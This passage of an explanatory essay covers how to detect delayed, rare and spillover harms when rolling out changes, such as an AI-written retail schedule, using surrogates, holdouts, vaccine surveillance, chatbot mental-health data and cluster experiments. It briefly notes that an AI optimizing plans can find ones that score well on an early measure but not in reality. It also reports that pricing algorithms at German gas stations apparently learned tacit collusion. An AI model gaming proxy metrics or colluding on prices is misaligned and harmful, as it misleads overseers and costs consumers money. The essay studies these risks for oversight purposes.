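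The extra heartbeats used as the surrogate did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them. If approval at each stage had depended on heart-monitor readings, the drugs would have passed every time.

### How common reversals are

Memorable cases like CAST may make reversals seem more common than they are. In August 2026, Sigerson and colleagues published the conclusions of a workshop with 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of the specialists weren't much worried about reversals and thought the literature overstates the problem because a reversal makes a more interesting paper. Microsoft had looked for an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the other direction, and couldn't find one.

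The size of an effect is less stable than its direction. A badge feature at Pinterest first raised daily use by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. At Pandora, an internet radio service, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. In both cases, a gate based on early measurements could be right about the direction and still be badly wrong about the amount of harm.

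The participants said reversals are more common when a change affects the quality or relevance of content, when a game uses "hyper monetization", which raises revenue until players leave, and when a pricing experiment's early results depend on how far ahead customers book, as at Airbnb. The booking problem probably doesn't apply to groceries. But a plan that earns more from existing customers by raising prices closely resembles hyper monetization, so the average experiment offers the retail chain little reassurance.

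Facebook's experience shows how long a reversal can take. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a random group of users for whom Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including those against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. A decision based on activity after one month would have favored removing the filters for everyone.

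Early measures can also make a good change look bad. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy," watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. A cautious gate would have stopped this change. If the aim is to prevent harm, stopping a good change is a less serious mistake than approving a harmful one, but an organization that often stops good changes will lose trust in the gate.

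Google had the same problem with advertising. Hohnhold and colleagues write that short tests might support showing more ads to make more money, but over months, people who see poor ads learn to ignore ads. This change in habits was hard to isolate because the immediate effect of extra ads is much larger and changes with the season. The engineers therefore showed two groups of users different ads for months, then showed both the same ads. Any remaining difference had to come from how the earlier ads had changed users' habits. The results led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which was good for users and the business.

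The long studies also gave Google a better early measure. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that people's habits changed because of the quality of the ads they had already seen, which Google can measure immediately. But each data point behind the model was usually a study of about three months, so even Google had very few data points.

### A plan with no precedents

The retail chain has no such studies, because it has never let an AI system write its schedules. Past experiments are the best remedy for the surrogate paradox. They assigned a change to people at random, so the change's effect on the surrogate had nothing to do with people's habits. Bibaut and colleagues use many such experiments to learn how the outcome responds when a company deliberately changes the surrogate, whereas observational records show only how the two vary together when nobody intervenes.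 According to Sigerson and colleagues, a company that wants to learn an index from experiments alone needs at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and many companies have too few.

The past experiments also have to be of the right kind. Workshop participants warned that an index learned from experiments with notifications could be very misleading for a change in ranking. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, studied 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company, and tried to predict effects on day 55 from the first 20 days. Assuming a linear relationship, they tested Prentice's condition and comparability together and clearly rejected the combination. Their alternative method gives the most weight to past experiments whose early results most resemble those of the new one. The chain has no past experiments, so it can't use this method.

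Comparability also requires that every combination of early measures in the pilot occurs in the old records. Store managers mostly repeat last month's rota with small changes, but an AI system might rewrite everyone's hours each week to follow the number of shoppers. No employee in the records has worked like that. The model will still produce a prediction for employees on the AI's rota, and its output won't show that the prediction is an extrapolation.

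A new kind of plan can also affect a surrogate in a different way than earlier plans did. Athey and colleagues give the example of an index trained to predict sales from clicks on informative ads, where people who click often buy. For a clickbait ad, the index predicts sales that don't happen. This kind of error becomes more likely if an AI system has searched thousands of possible plans for one that scores well on the early measure, even without any intent to deceive.

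Finally, the plan continues after the pilot. A schedule that stays in force keeps wearing people down in the seventh month, and measurements from the second month can't capture all of that harm. Sigerson and colleagues point out that permanent changes violate the classical surrogacy assumptions by definition.

These are reasons to use surrogates cautiously, but they're still better than counting resignations for two weeks. Suppose the chain's index catches late harm 65% of the time, as often as Netflix's index found improvements. If the other factors stay the same, the probability of detecting harm rises from under 0.02 to 0.21. If the plan then passes, the estimated chance of harm falls from 20% to about 17%. That's a real gain from data the chain already has, but it hardly justifies expanding from 10 stores to 200.

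The chain is more likely to judge the plan correctly if it chooses several early measures, each tied to a different way the harm could arise. Missed shifts may reveal clashes with childcare, while requests for fewer hours may reveal exhaustion. Athey and colleagues show that several imperfect measures generally leave less bias than one. An index of these measures often gives a more precise estimate than the real outcome would, but the chain should still distrust a narrow margin of error, because it covers only statistical noise and not the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

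If early measurements predict a bad outcome, that is enough reason to pause the plan while someone investigates. The chain has reason to move to a slightly larger stage when the predicted outcome is good, as long as it keeps measuring the actual outcome in the first ten stores.

### Keeping some stores off the plan

To measure the outcome itself, the chain could keep a *holdout group*, people or units that stay off a change long enough to reveal its lasting effect. Before the rollout, it could pick 20 stores at random and leave them on the old prices and schedules for two years. By then, 94% of the harm would have appeared, according to the curve at the start of this section.

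Online platforms check the decisions they make on early data by using holdouts, which are groups of users who don't receive a team's changes. Cunningham and colleagues describe companies that decide on individual launches after one or two weeks, but judge a team over 6 to 12 months by comparing users who received its changes with the holdout. A team can do badly on the longer comparison even if each of its launches looked good at first.

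If the plan is worth $50,000 a year to each store, keeping 20 stores off it for two years costs the chain $2 million, and the chain also has to run two sets of prices and rotas. Platforms have similar problems, because engineers have to maintain the old version and some users go without a better product. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms therefore usually reserve dedicated long-term holdouts for their most important changes.

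If the plan turns out to be harmful, 7,200 employees will have worked under it, and only the 800 in the holdout will have been protected. The holdout helps the chain detect harm but doesn't prevent it, so it is most useful when the chain can still reverse the plan or compensate people. The chain could instead leave the plan in 10 stores for a year and keep it out of the other 190. That would expose only 400 employees, but if the plan is good, the delay would cost $9.5 million.

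A holdout is also harder to interpret if the AI system keeps revising its plan. After two years, the comparison shows the combined effect of every version the stores used, and the current version may be only a month old. Many long experiments on online platforms have this problem. The chain can reduce it by freezing the plan in a few stores, though it must then run a third arrangement.

Even one long comparison also lets the chain test its index, by writing down what the index predicted after two months and checking the prediction a year later. The workshop participants agreed that nobody can validate an index without some long experiments, and that even a few are very valuable. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results. If several retailers adopt similar scheduling systems, they could build such a library together, and later adopters would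 have precedents for judging their own plans.

In one of the longest-running holdouts, Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users free of ads since 2013, without telling them. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this group in 2022 to test whether years of ads had made Facebook less valuable to people. They offered 53,166 users in 13 countries choices with real money at stake to measure how much each would need to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. The typical amount was $31.04 for users with ads and $31.95 for users without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, users with ads spent 9.4% less time on the site.

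Nine years was long enough for any harm to appear, but the study could reliably detect only differences of about $3.18 a month or more, which is 10% of Facebook's value to a user. A loss of $2 a month is within the study's margin of error and would total $6 billion a month across 3 billion users.

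## Harm that is rare or thinly spread: how many cases a stage needs

Waiting longer doesn't help if a stage has too few people in it, and even Facebook's nine-year holdout could have missed a small loss. In the retail chain, a plan could hurt a few employees so badly that even one case would matter, but the pilot stores might not include any of them. The plan could also cost every customer a dollar a month. All 50,000 customers in the pilot would then lose money, but the loss would be hard to detect because grocery bills normally vary by much more than a dollar from month to month.

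Rare harm and thinly spread harm need different measurements. Severe injuries to eight people barely change an average taken over 8,000, and incident reports miss small losses spread across many people because nobody reports losing a dollar.

### A few people badly harmed

Suppose the new schedules pair late closings with early openings, and as a result one employee in 1,000 falls asleep while driving home and crashes. The chance that this happens to none of the 400 employees in the pilot is

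$$0.999^{400} \approx 0.67.$$

Two times out of three, the stage ends without a case. Across all 8,000 employees, the chain should expect eight.

The *rule of three* gives the highest rate of harm that is still plausible after a stage with no cases. If each person has a chance $q$ of being harmed, the chance of no case among $n$ people is $(1-q)^n$. Setting that to 5% and solving for $q$ gives

$$q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

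which is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. For 400 employees the limit is 0.75%, or one in 133. At that rate the plan would badly harm 60 people across the chain, so a pilot without a crash is compatible with anything from none to 60.

To lower the limit to one in 1,000, the chain would need to find no cases among 3,000 employees, or 75 stores. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a stage of that size would injure three people on average, so the chain can rule out a rare harm by counting cases only if it exposes enough people for that harm to be likely.

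The rule also assumes the chain hears about every case. If half of the injured employees never tell their employer, a pilot of 400 is equivalent to one of 200 with full reporting, and the limit doubles to 1.5%.

### Everybody slightly worse off

For a small shift in an average, the required number of people depends on how much the measure normally varies. Let $\delta$ be the shift the chain wants to detect and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the measure from person to person. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, each of two equal groups needs

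$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

If the plan adds $1 to the average monthly bill, and bills have a standard deviation of $150, the chain needs $16 \times 150^2 = 360{,}000$ customers in each group to detect the increase. Detecting a 50-cent increase would take four times as many.

The pilot has 50,000 customers, and the 950,000 in the other stores make a very large control group. This makes its chance of detecting a $1 rise a little better than the formula suggests, but still only about 31%. For the pilot to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise, the rise would have to be about $1.93 a month, which would cost the chain's million customers $23 million a year. Even the $1.93 figure is optimistic, because the formula assumes that customers are independent, and people who shop at the same store are not.

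For prices, the chain can avoid the problem. It has both price lists, so it can calculate what each customer's purchases from the month before the plan would cost at the new prices. That calculation has no sampling noise and would reveal a $1 rise before the pilot starts. It leaves out how customers respond, for example by switching to a cheaper brand, but it covers most of what the chain wants to know. The chain can't do a similar calculation for how tired a new rota makes people.

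### What the RotaShield trials missed

Vaccine regulators face the problem of rare harm when they decide whether millions of healthy children should receive a product tested on thousands. RotaShield was the first US vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports results from 27 trials of several candidate vaccines, all run before RotaShield was approved. Intussusception, a bowel obstruction that can require surgery, occurred in 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo. At the placebo group's rate, about two of the vaccinated infants would have had it without the vaccine. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

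US regulators licensed the vaccine on August 31, 1998. The label listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and doctors were asked to report any cases. By early June 1999, the national system for voluntary reports had received ten reports of intussusception after this vaccine, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. It had received four for all other vaccines combined in the previous eight years. Most of the new cases followed the first dose, and most began within a week of a dose.

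By July 7 there were 15 reports. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* compared them with the number to expect by chance. Before the vaccine, New York hospitals had admitted 51 infants with the condition per 100,000 infants per year. The manufacturer estimated that doctors had given 1.5 million doses, so in the week after a dose, chance alone would produce about

$$1{,}500{,}000 \times \frac{1}{52} \times \frac{51}{100{,}000} \approx 15$$

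cases. Only 11 of the reported cases among infants vaccinated before June had begun within a week. On these figures, the vaccine looked harmless.

Both the expected and observed numbers of cases were probably wrong. *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (Peter and Myers, 2002) summarizes later research that put the number of doses at about 1 million and found that the voluntary system had captured 47% of cases. With those figures, the expected number falls to about 10 and the observed number rises to about 23.

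CDC knew that the reports were incomplete, so it looked for other data. Among infants in a Northern California health plan, the rate of intussusception in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, but with so few cases the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Preliminary data from Minnesota showed a similar rate after vaccination. CDC acknowledged that none of this was conclusive, but on July 16 it recommended postponing the vaccine because the three sources agreed. The next rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would do little harm. Vaccination would have continued if the gate had required statistical significance.

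Larger studies then confirmed the risk. In one, vaccinated infants were 37 times as likely as unvaccinated ones to develop the condition three to seven days after the first dose. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) reports that more than 500,000 infants had received at least one dose by then. Early estimates put the risk at one extra case per 2,500 to 5,000 infants. Peter and Myers report that experts settled on about one in 10,000, with a range from one in 5,000 to one in 12,000.

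At a rate of one in 10,000, the vaccine would have caused about 50 cases among those 500,000 infants, but only one among the 10,054 in the trials. The trial cases were also misleading about timing, because all five infants had received a second or third dose, while the later studies found by far the greatest risk after the first.

Manufacturers responded with much bigger trials. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) followed 34,035 vaccinated infants and 34,003 on a placebo, and found six cases of intussusception in the vaccine group and five in the placebo group in the six weeks after a dose. NEJM Journal Watch reports that surveillance after approval still found one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants for this vaccine and another new one. The trial was too small to exclude a risk that low. Even if intussusception never occurred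 without a vaccine, finding no cases among 34,035 vaccinated infants would only have shown, by the rule of three, that the risk was below about 9 per 100,000.

### Counting defined harms as they happen

Because any affordable trial will miss some harm, US health officials also wanted to find that harm sooner after release. They already had the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which CDC and several health plans had set up in 1990. It came to cover more than nine million people at a time. Investigators can use it for *active surveillance*, which means checking the records of everyone who received a vaccine, whether or not anyone has reported a problem.

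Before monitoring starts, the investigators choose which harms to look for and how long after vaccination to look for each. They use older records to estimate how many cases would occur in that period without the vaccine. They then compare the actual count with the expected one every week. When Davis and his colleagues replayed historical records week by week, this procedure detected the RotaShield problem relatively easily.

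The retail chain could do the same with serious injuries, at work or on the way home. Suppose it has recorded five a year per 1,000 employees, and the plan has reached 50 stores with 2,000 employees in total. The chain should expect 10 injuries a year in those stores even if the plan has no effect.

If managers test the count every month at the usual 5% level, they give chance 12 opportunities a year to produce a false alarm. With 12 independent tests, the chance of at least one would be 46%. Monthly totals overlap, so the real figure is lower, but it is well above 5%. The *maximized sequential probability ratio test* (MaxSPRT), which the Datalink uses, corrects for this by setting a stricter threshold for the whole period in advance. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the formula for counts. If $c$ is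 the number of cases so far and $\mu$ is the number expected, then whenever $c$ is greater than $\mu$,

$$LLR = (\mu - c) + c \ln\frac{c}{\mu}.$$

This *log-likelihood ratio* measures how much better a raised rate explains the count than the background rate does. The alarm goes off when the ratio reaches a critical value, which depends on how many cases the investigators expect by the planned end of monitoring. If they expect 10 cases and require at least three before any alarm, the critical value is 3.06. This keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole year at 5%, however often the managers check the count.

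After a little more than three and a half months, the chain expects three injuries. If there have been eight, the ratio is

$$(3-8) + 8\ln\frac{8}{3} \approx 2.85,$$

just under the threshold. With nine it is 3.89, and the alarm goes off. A test designed for a single look at that moment would have raised the alarm at seven, so the freedom to keep looking costs two more injuries.

In an earlier version of the test, investigators had to choose the size of increase to look for. Davis describes how this could lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. If a vaccine raised a risk by 20%, a test for a 20% increase could raise an alarm while a test for a doubling indicated that the vaccine was safe. MaxSPRT avoids the choice by estimating the increase from the data.

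Kulldorff and Silva also calculate how often the test detects a real increase. The table applies their figures to one year of monitoring in the retail chain.

| Stores on the plan | Injuries expected in a year | Chance of detecting a 50% increase | A doubling | A tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 16% | 32% | 65% |
| 25 | 5 | 22% | 51% | 91% |
| 50 | 10 | 32% | 73% | 99% |
| 100 | 20 | 49% | 94% | over 99% |

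If the plan doubled the rate of serious injuries for a year in the 10-store pilot, the test would miss it two times out of three. With 50 stores, the test would usually detect a doubling, after about five months on average. By then, roughly eight people would have been seriously hurt, four of them because of the plan.

A count across all 200 stores would still miss the harm from drowsy driving. It adds eight injuries a year to the 40 that happen anyway, and chance alone often moves a count of 40 by six or more. The chain would do better to count only car crashes within two hours of a late shift. If it normally has one of those a year, eight more would be obvious. Contemporary Pediatrics reports a real example involving the two newer rotavirus vaccines. Six cases within a week of one vaccine were a significant warning because the background rate implied fewer than one, but eight cases after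 the other were not, since the background rate implied about seven.

A narrow definition works only for a harm that somebody has thought of, and only if the background rate is stable. When the Datalink team tested its system on old records, an older whooping-cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although trials had shown the opposite. The health plans had probably become better at recording seizures over the years, which made the newer vaccine look worse. The expected result appeared once the team adjusted for the trend. The retail chain would make the same mistake if its plan came with an app that made injuries easier to report.

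Late records also cause problems. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential tests assume the data behind earlier looks won't change. An injury claim that arrives in May for a February accident breaks that assumption.

The chain's biggest limitation is its size. No statistical method can get as much information from its 8,000 employees as from the Datalink's nine million patients. The Datalink reached that number by combining health plans. Each plan kept identifying records behind its own firewall and shared little more than weekly counts by age and sex. Retailers that use similar scheduling systems could pool injury counts in the same way.

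### Rare harm among chatbot users

AI companies have so many users that even rare signs of distress appear in large numbers of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. The Decoder calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, this is about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal intent.

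At rates this low, small measurement errors matter a lot. OpenAI notes that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. If its method wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, that would be 400,000 people a week, or most of the 560,000. The company doesn't publish the error rate, and it warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

It also reported that a model update had reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80%. This measures the model's behavior, and users' health could improve by much less, or not at all.

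Researchers who start from harmed people find far smaller numbers. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) looked for incidents involving chatbots and self-harm and, after removing duplicates and general warnings, found one individual case from 2024 and three from 2025. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 accounts from people who believed that chatbots had harmed someone's mental health. It used these self-selected reports because no surveillance data existed, and did not try to estimate how common such harm is or determine whether chatbots caused it.

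Medical records let researchers count cases within a known population. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, researchers searched records for words such as "ChatGPT", and three raters then read the notes, according to *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. Of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care there since December 2022, the raters classified 28 (0.013%) as having psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). A similar search of psychiatric records in one Danish region found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, Aarhus University's *New research* reports. Søren Østergaard, who worked on the Danish study, told Futurism that it had found only "the tip of the iceberg", because it could detect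 only cases recorded in patients' notes.

The Vanderbilt figure of 0.013% and OpenAI's 0.07% measure different things. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, whatever the cause. The Vanderbilt team counted patients whose clinicians had mentioned AI in writing and for whom the raters saw a link.

Neither number measures how much illness chatbots cause. People who are already unwell use ChatGPT too, and OpenAI's estimate has no expected count to compare it with, such as the number of similar people who would show the same signs in a week without ChatGPT. The 0.07% is therefore consistent with chatbots making things worse or helping. The Vanderbilt raters judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of their cases, but they had to guess from notes how the patients would have fared without it.

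Timing is better evidence, though still weak here. Twenty-four of the 28 Vanderbilt cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, in May 2024. If the cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have come after the release. But ChatGPT's audience was also growing, and clinicians had increasing reason to ask about it. The RotaShield cases clustered within days of a recorded dose, but chatbot use rarely has such a clear starting point.

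A company could compare a new model with the old one by giving the new model to a random group of users. Two groups of 8 million, each 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025, would each contain about 5,600 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. By the sample-size formula, the company could detect a change of about 5% in that number within a week. False flags would inflate both groups' counts about equally, unless the new model changed how people write. The comparison would show whether the new model is worse than the old one, but not how either affects people compared with having no chatbot.

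## Effects that spill over: finding a comparison in markets and organizations

Two random groups of ChatGPT users make a fair comparison because one person's conversations barely affect anyone else's. Shops affect each other more, because customers choose between them, employees move from one to another, and competitors watch their prices. A plan in 10 of the retail chain's stores can therefore change what happens in the 190 control stores, which then no longer show what would have happened without the plan. Statisticians call this problem *interference*. An effect on people or units that weren't meant to receive the change is a *spillover*.

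Suppose a pilot store and an ordinary store in the same town each sell $100,000 of groceries a week. After the pilot store changes its prices, it sells $106,000 and the ordinary store sells $96,000, because the pilot store took $4,000 in sales from the ordinary store and $2,000 from competitors. The gap between them is 10% of normal sales. Once both stores adopt the plan, neither can take sales from the other, and each gains only 2%.

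Spillovers can also hide harm. If the new rotas leave gaps that employees from nearby stores have to fill, overtime might rise by four hours a month in the pilot stores and by three in the control stores. The comparison would then show an increase of only one hour. Google has a similar problem with systems that pass each job through several programs in turn, and recommends that a job stay with either the canary or the control throughout. The store chain could ban staff transfers between the two groups, but it can't control where customers shop.

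Some reactions don't start until the plan is large. A national competitor may ignore new prices in 10 stores but respond to them in 200, so even a perfect comparison in the first stage would miss that response.

### Measuring the distortion at Airbnb

The best-known spillover in online marketplaces occurs when buyers who receive a change use up supply that buyers in the control group would otherwise have had. Delarue and Karakolios (2025) call this "cannibalization" in *Pricing Experiments in Matching Marketplaces under Interference*. The same thing can happen among sellers. In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) ran a pricing test at Airbnb in two ways at once to measure how much this kind of spillover distorted the results.

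For several days in March 2019, Airbnb raised the fee that guests pay on some listings and lowered it on others. The team first sorted 2.6 million listings into clusters of up to 1,000 that tended to interest the same guests. In a random quarter of the clusters, each listing separately got the higher or lower fee, so a guest could see both side by side. In each of the other clusters, all the listings got the same fee.

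The higher fee reduced bookings by an estimated 0.345 per listing in the test that randomized single listings, and by 0.277 in the test that randomized whole clusters. Analyzing the two tests together, Holtz and colleagues attribute about 20% of the first estimate to interference, give or take 9 percentage points. A guest put off by a higher fee could book a cheaper listing nearby, which counted as a loss for the higher-fee group and a gain for the other. If every listing had charged the higher fee, that guest would have had no cheaper listing to move to.

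The true distortion was probably larger, because guests also compare listings in different clusters. Earlier work that Holtz and colleagues cite found that simple marketplace tests can overstate effects by up to 100%. The error exaggerated the harm at Airbnb, which would have made a gate too cautious, but it exaggerates the benefit in the grocery example.

### Randomizing whole towns

The retail chain could copy the second Airbnb test by randomizing whole towns. All stores in the chosen towns would adopt the plan, stores in the other towns would keep the old prices and rotas, and the chain would compare the two groups. Most customers who switch stores would then stay within the same group.

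This fails if many people shop or work across town boundaries. It also fails for any part of the plan whose effects aren't confined to one area. For example, a supplier that loses money under the new terms in one region might charge the whole chain more. Using larger areas reduces spillover between them but gives the chain fewer areas to compare.

Having few groups is costly because people in the same group resemble one another. A wet weekend or a rival's sale affects all of a store's customers at once, so 5,000 of them provide much less information than 5,000 people from all over the country. The *design effect* is the factor by which this similarity increases the number of people a test needs:

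$$1 + (m-1)\,r.$$

Here $m$ is the number of people per group, and $r$ is the share of the total variation that lies between groups. If $r$ is 0.01 for the chain's stores, the design effect is

$$1 + 4{,}999 \times 0.01 \approx 51.$$

The chain's million customers then provide as much information as about 19,600 independent customers, and the 50,000 customers in the 10-store stage provide as much as about 980.

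Even an $r$ of 0.01, which leaves 99% of the variation between customers of the same store, multiplies the smallest increase in the average bill that the pilot can reliably detect by $\sqrt{51}$, or about 7. This raises the earlier figure of $1.93 a month, which treated customers as independent, to nearly $14.

Measuring more customers in the same stores adds little information, because each store counts as at most $1/r = 100$ independent customers. Surveying 500 customers per store would provide 85% as much information as surveying all 5,000. The chain would learn more by adding stores or by comparing each store with its own past, which lowers $r$ by removing permanent differences between neighborhoods. The problem is milder for employees, because there are only 40 per store. With the same $r$, the design effect is 1.39, so the pilot's 400 employees count as about 290 independent ones.

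Airbnb's clustered test also yielded less information per listing, roughly 40% as much as the other test. It had three times as many listings but was only slightly more precise.

With a handful of regions, there is a stricter limit. Suppose the chain has six regions and picks three at random for the plan. It could have picked three regions in 20 different ways. To calculate a *randomization p-value*, an analyst assumes that the plan made no difference and counts how many of the 20 choices would have given a result at least as bad as the real one. Even if all three regions on the plan do worse than all three others, the real choice is still one of the 20, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is

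$$\frac{1}{20} = 0.05.$$

If just one of the other regions has a bad quarter for unrelated reasons, the p-value will usually be higher. With four of eight regions on the plan, the lowest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. If management has only six regions and requires a p-value below 0.05 to raise an alarm, no result can trigger one.

### Switching the plan on and off

If a market is too connected to divide by place, a company can divide it by time. In a *switchback* experiment, the company randomly chooses periods in which the whole market follows the plan, then compares them with the periods in which it doesn't. Over many switches, the effects of weekends and holidays tend to even out, which doesn't happen in a single before-and-after comparison.

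*Banner Ads Considered Harmful* describes a test of whether ads drove readers away from Gwern's personal website. Gwern randomly switched the ads on or off for the whole site in two-day blocks and compared total traffic over 288 days in 2017. Showing ads to randomly chosen visitors would have missed part of the effect, because an annoyed reader might also not share the page, and the people who then never visited wouldn't be in either group. The ads reduced traffic by an estimated 9.7%, far more than the roughly 3% loss at which they would stop being worthwhile.

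The test nearly went wrong because each visitor's browser supplied the date, so visitors in other time zones saw ads on days meant to be ad-free. Gwern had to correct for this. Traffic on one day also resembles traffic on the next, so the 251,000 visits provided much less information than 251,000 independent visits would have.

Switchbacks fail when the effects of one period carry over into the next. Holtz and colleagues note that Airbnb's guests often visit over days or weeks before booking, so a guest may see one price and book under another. Grocery customers may stock up in a cheap week and buy less the week after. With work schedules, an employee exhausted by two weeks on the AI's rota will still be tired during the next two weeks without it, so the plan will look better than it is. Longer periods reduce the carryover but leave fewer periods to compare, so a switchback is close to useless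 for harm that takes months to appear.

### Starting in random order

If the chain expects to adopt the plan everywhere, it can randomize when each region starts. Each month, it compares the regions already on the plan with those still waiting. This suits an organization that would roll the plan out gradually anyway. Gwern quotes Google's account of one of its launches that reduced ads on mobile search pages. The change reached another 10% of traffic each week for ten weeks, while some users stayed off it. Engineers could see the immediate effect in each new group and how users' habits kept changing in the older groups.

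The comparison works only while some regions are still waiting. On the earlier schedule, with the number of stores doubling every two weeks, the chain would have no waiting stores left to compare against after ten weeks, long before most of the late harm appeared. Employees in the waiting stores may also hear what is coming and leave early, which makes the plan look better by comparison.

Harm that grows over time can mislead an analyst even when the data look complete. Suppose the plan causes two extra resignations in a region's first quarter and six in its second, and that the North starts in January and the South in April. From January–March to April–June, extra resignations rise by four in the North and by two in the South. An analyst might treat the North as a stable control because it was on the plan throughout, and would then conclude that the plan prevented two resignations in the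 South. To avoid this mistake, the chain should compare regions that have just started the plan only with regions that haven't started, and keep at least a few regions waiting until the late effects have had time to appear.

### Building a control from other regions

Sometimes nobody randomized anything. Management may have already launched the plan in one region because its director volunteered. An analyst can then build a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of regions without the plan that follows the chosen region's past as closely as possible. If $Y_{1t}$ is the outcome in the region with the plan at time $t$, and $Y_{jt}$ is the outcome in another region $j$, the estimated effect is

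$$\hat\tau_t = Y_{1t} - \sum_j w_j Y_{jt},$$

where the weights $w_j$ are not negative and add up to 1.

Suppose the East adopts the plan. Before that, it had 17 resignations a month per 1,000 employees, while the West had 15 and the South 20. Weights of 0.6 on the West and 0.4 on the South match the East's figure, because $0.6 \times 15 + 0.4 \times 20 = 17$. If the West later has 16 and the South 21, the synthetic control rises to 18. If the East then has 22, the estimated effect is four extra resignations a month per 1,000 employees. In practice, the weights should match a long run of past months, because matching one number is easy and is only weak evidence that the comparison is sound.

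A good match to the past doesn't rule out a coincidence, such as a better-paying employer opening in the East. The method also fails if the plan affects the West and the South, for instance because a competitor responds nationally. To judge whether the gap is unusually large, the analyst can repeat the calculation for each of the other regions as if it had adopted the plan. With six regions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, which occurs when the East's gap is the largest.

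### When both gas stations use pricing software

Pricing software became widely available to German gas stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) used the prices of every station in the country from 2016 to 2018 to study how the software affected margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices.

No public record shows which stations use the software, so the team looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. If at least two of these changed within four weeks, the team counted the station as an adopter. About 30% of stations qualified, mostly from mid-2017. Well-managed stations might be more likely both to adopt the software and to raise their margins. To separate the software's effect from that of good management, the team predicted each station's adoption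 from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that headquarters doesn't base its decision on conditions at one station.

Average margins didn't change significantly at stations with no competitor in their ZIP code. In places with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted. If both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents per liter, or about 38%, compared with places where neither did. Prices rose by 4 cents per liter, which is €2 on a 50-liter tank. Margins didn't begin to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted.

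The delay suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. Once both stations had adopted the programs, each was more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately, but no more likely to match its increases. A station has little to gain from cutting its price if it expects the other to match the cut immediately. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when sellers keep prices high without an agreement.

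The published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), found the same pattern in places with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), by two of the same researchers, Clark and Ershov, summarizes the later analysis, which used a revised set of signs to identify adopters. This reduced the share of adopters to about 20% and raised the estimated average effect of adoption on margins from 9% to about 15%. The increase where all stations adopted was still almost 40%.

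For a study without an experiment, this is strong evidence, but the team had to infer who used the software and couldn't tell whether rivals used the same product. The 2020 version also counted faster reactions as one sign of adoption, so the method itself would produce some increase in instant matching. That doesn't explain why the stations matched only price cuts. The team knows of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any of the companies.

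Suppose a careful owner of one of these stations tries the software for three months. Margins, sales and complaints stay the same, so the trial passes. The rival across the road runs its own trial a little later, with the same result. A year after that, drivers pay 4 cents more per liter at both stations, but both trials ended long ago. If the owner compares the two stations, the difference is small because both prices have risen. The owner also has no reason to look for a problem, having bought the software to raise margins.

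An experiment could have found the harm if it had randomized whole towns, had every station in the chosen towns adopt the software, and run for well over a year. No single owner can arrange that, but the software's vendor might be able to. A regulator could at least collect the data, starting with the census of pricing software that Clark and Ershov recommend.

### Language models as sellers

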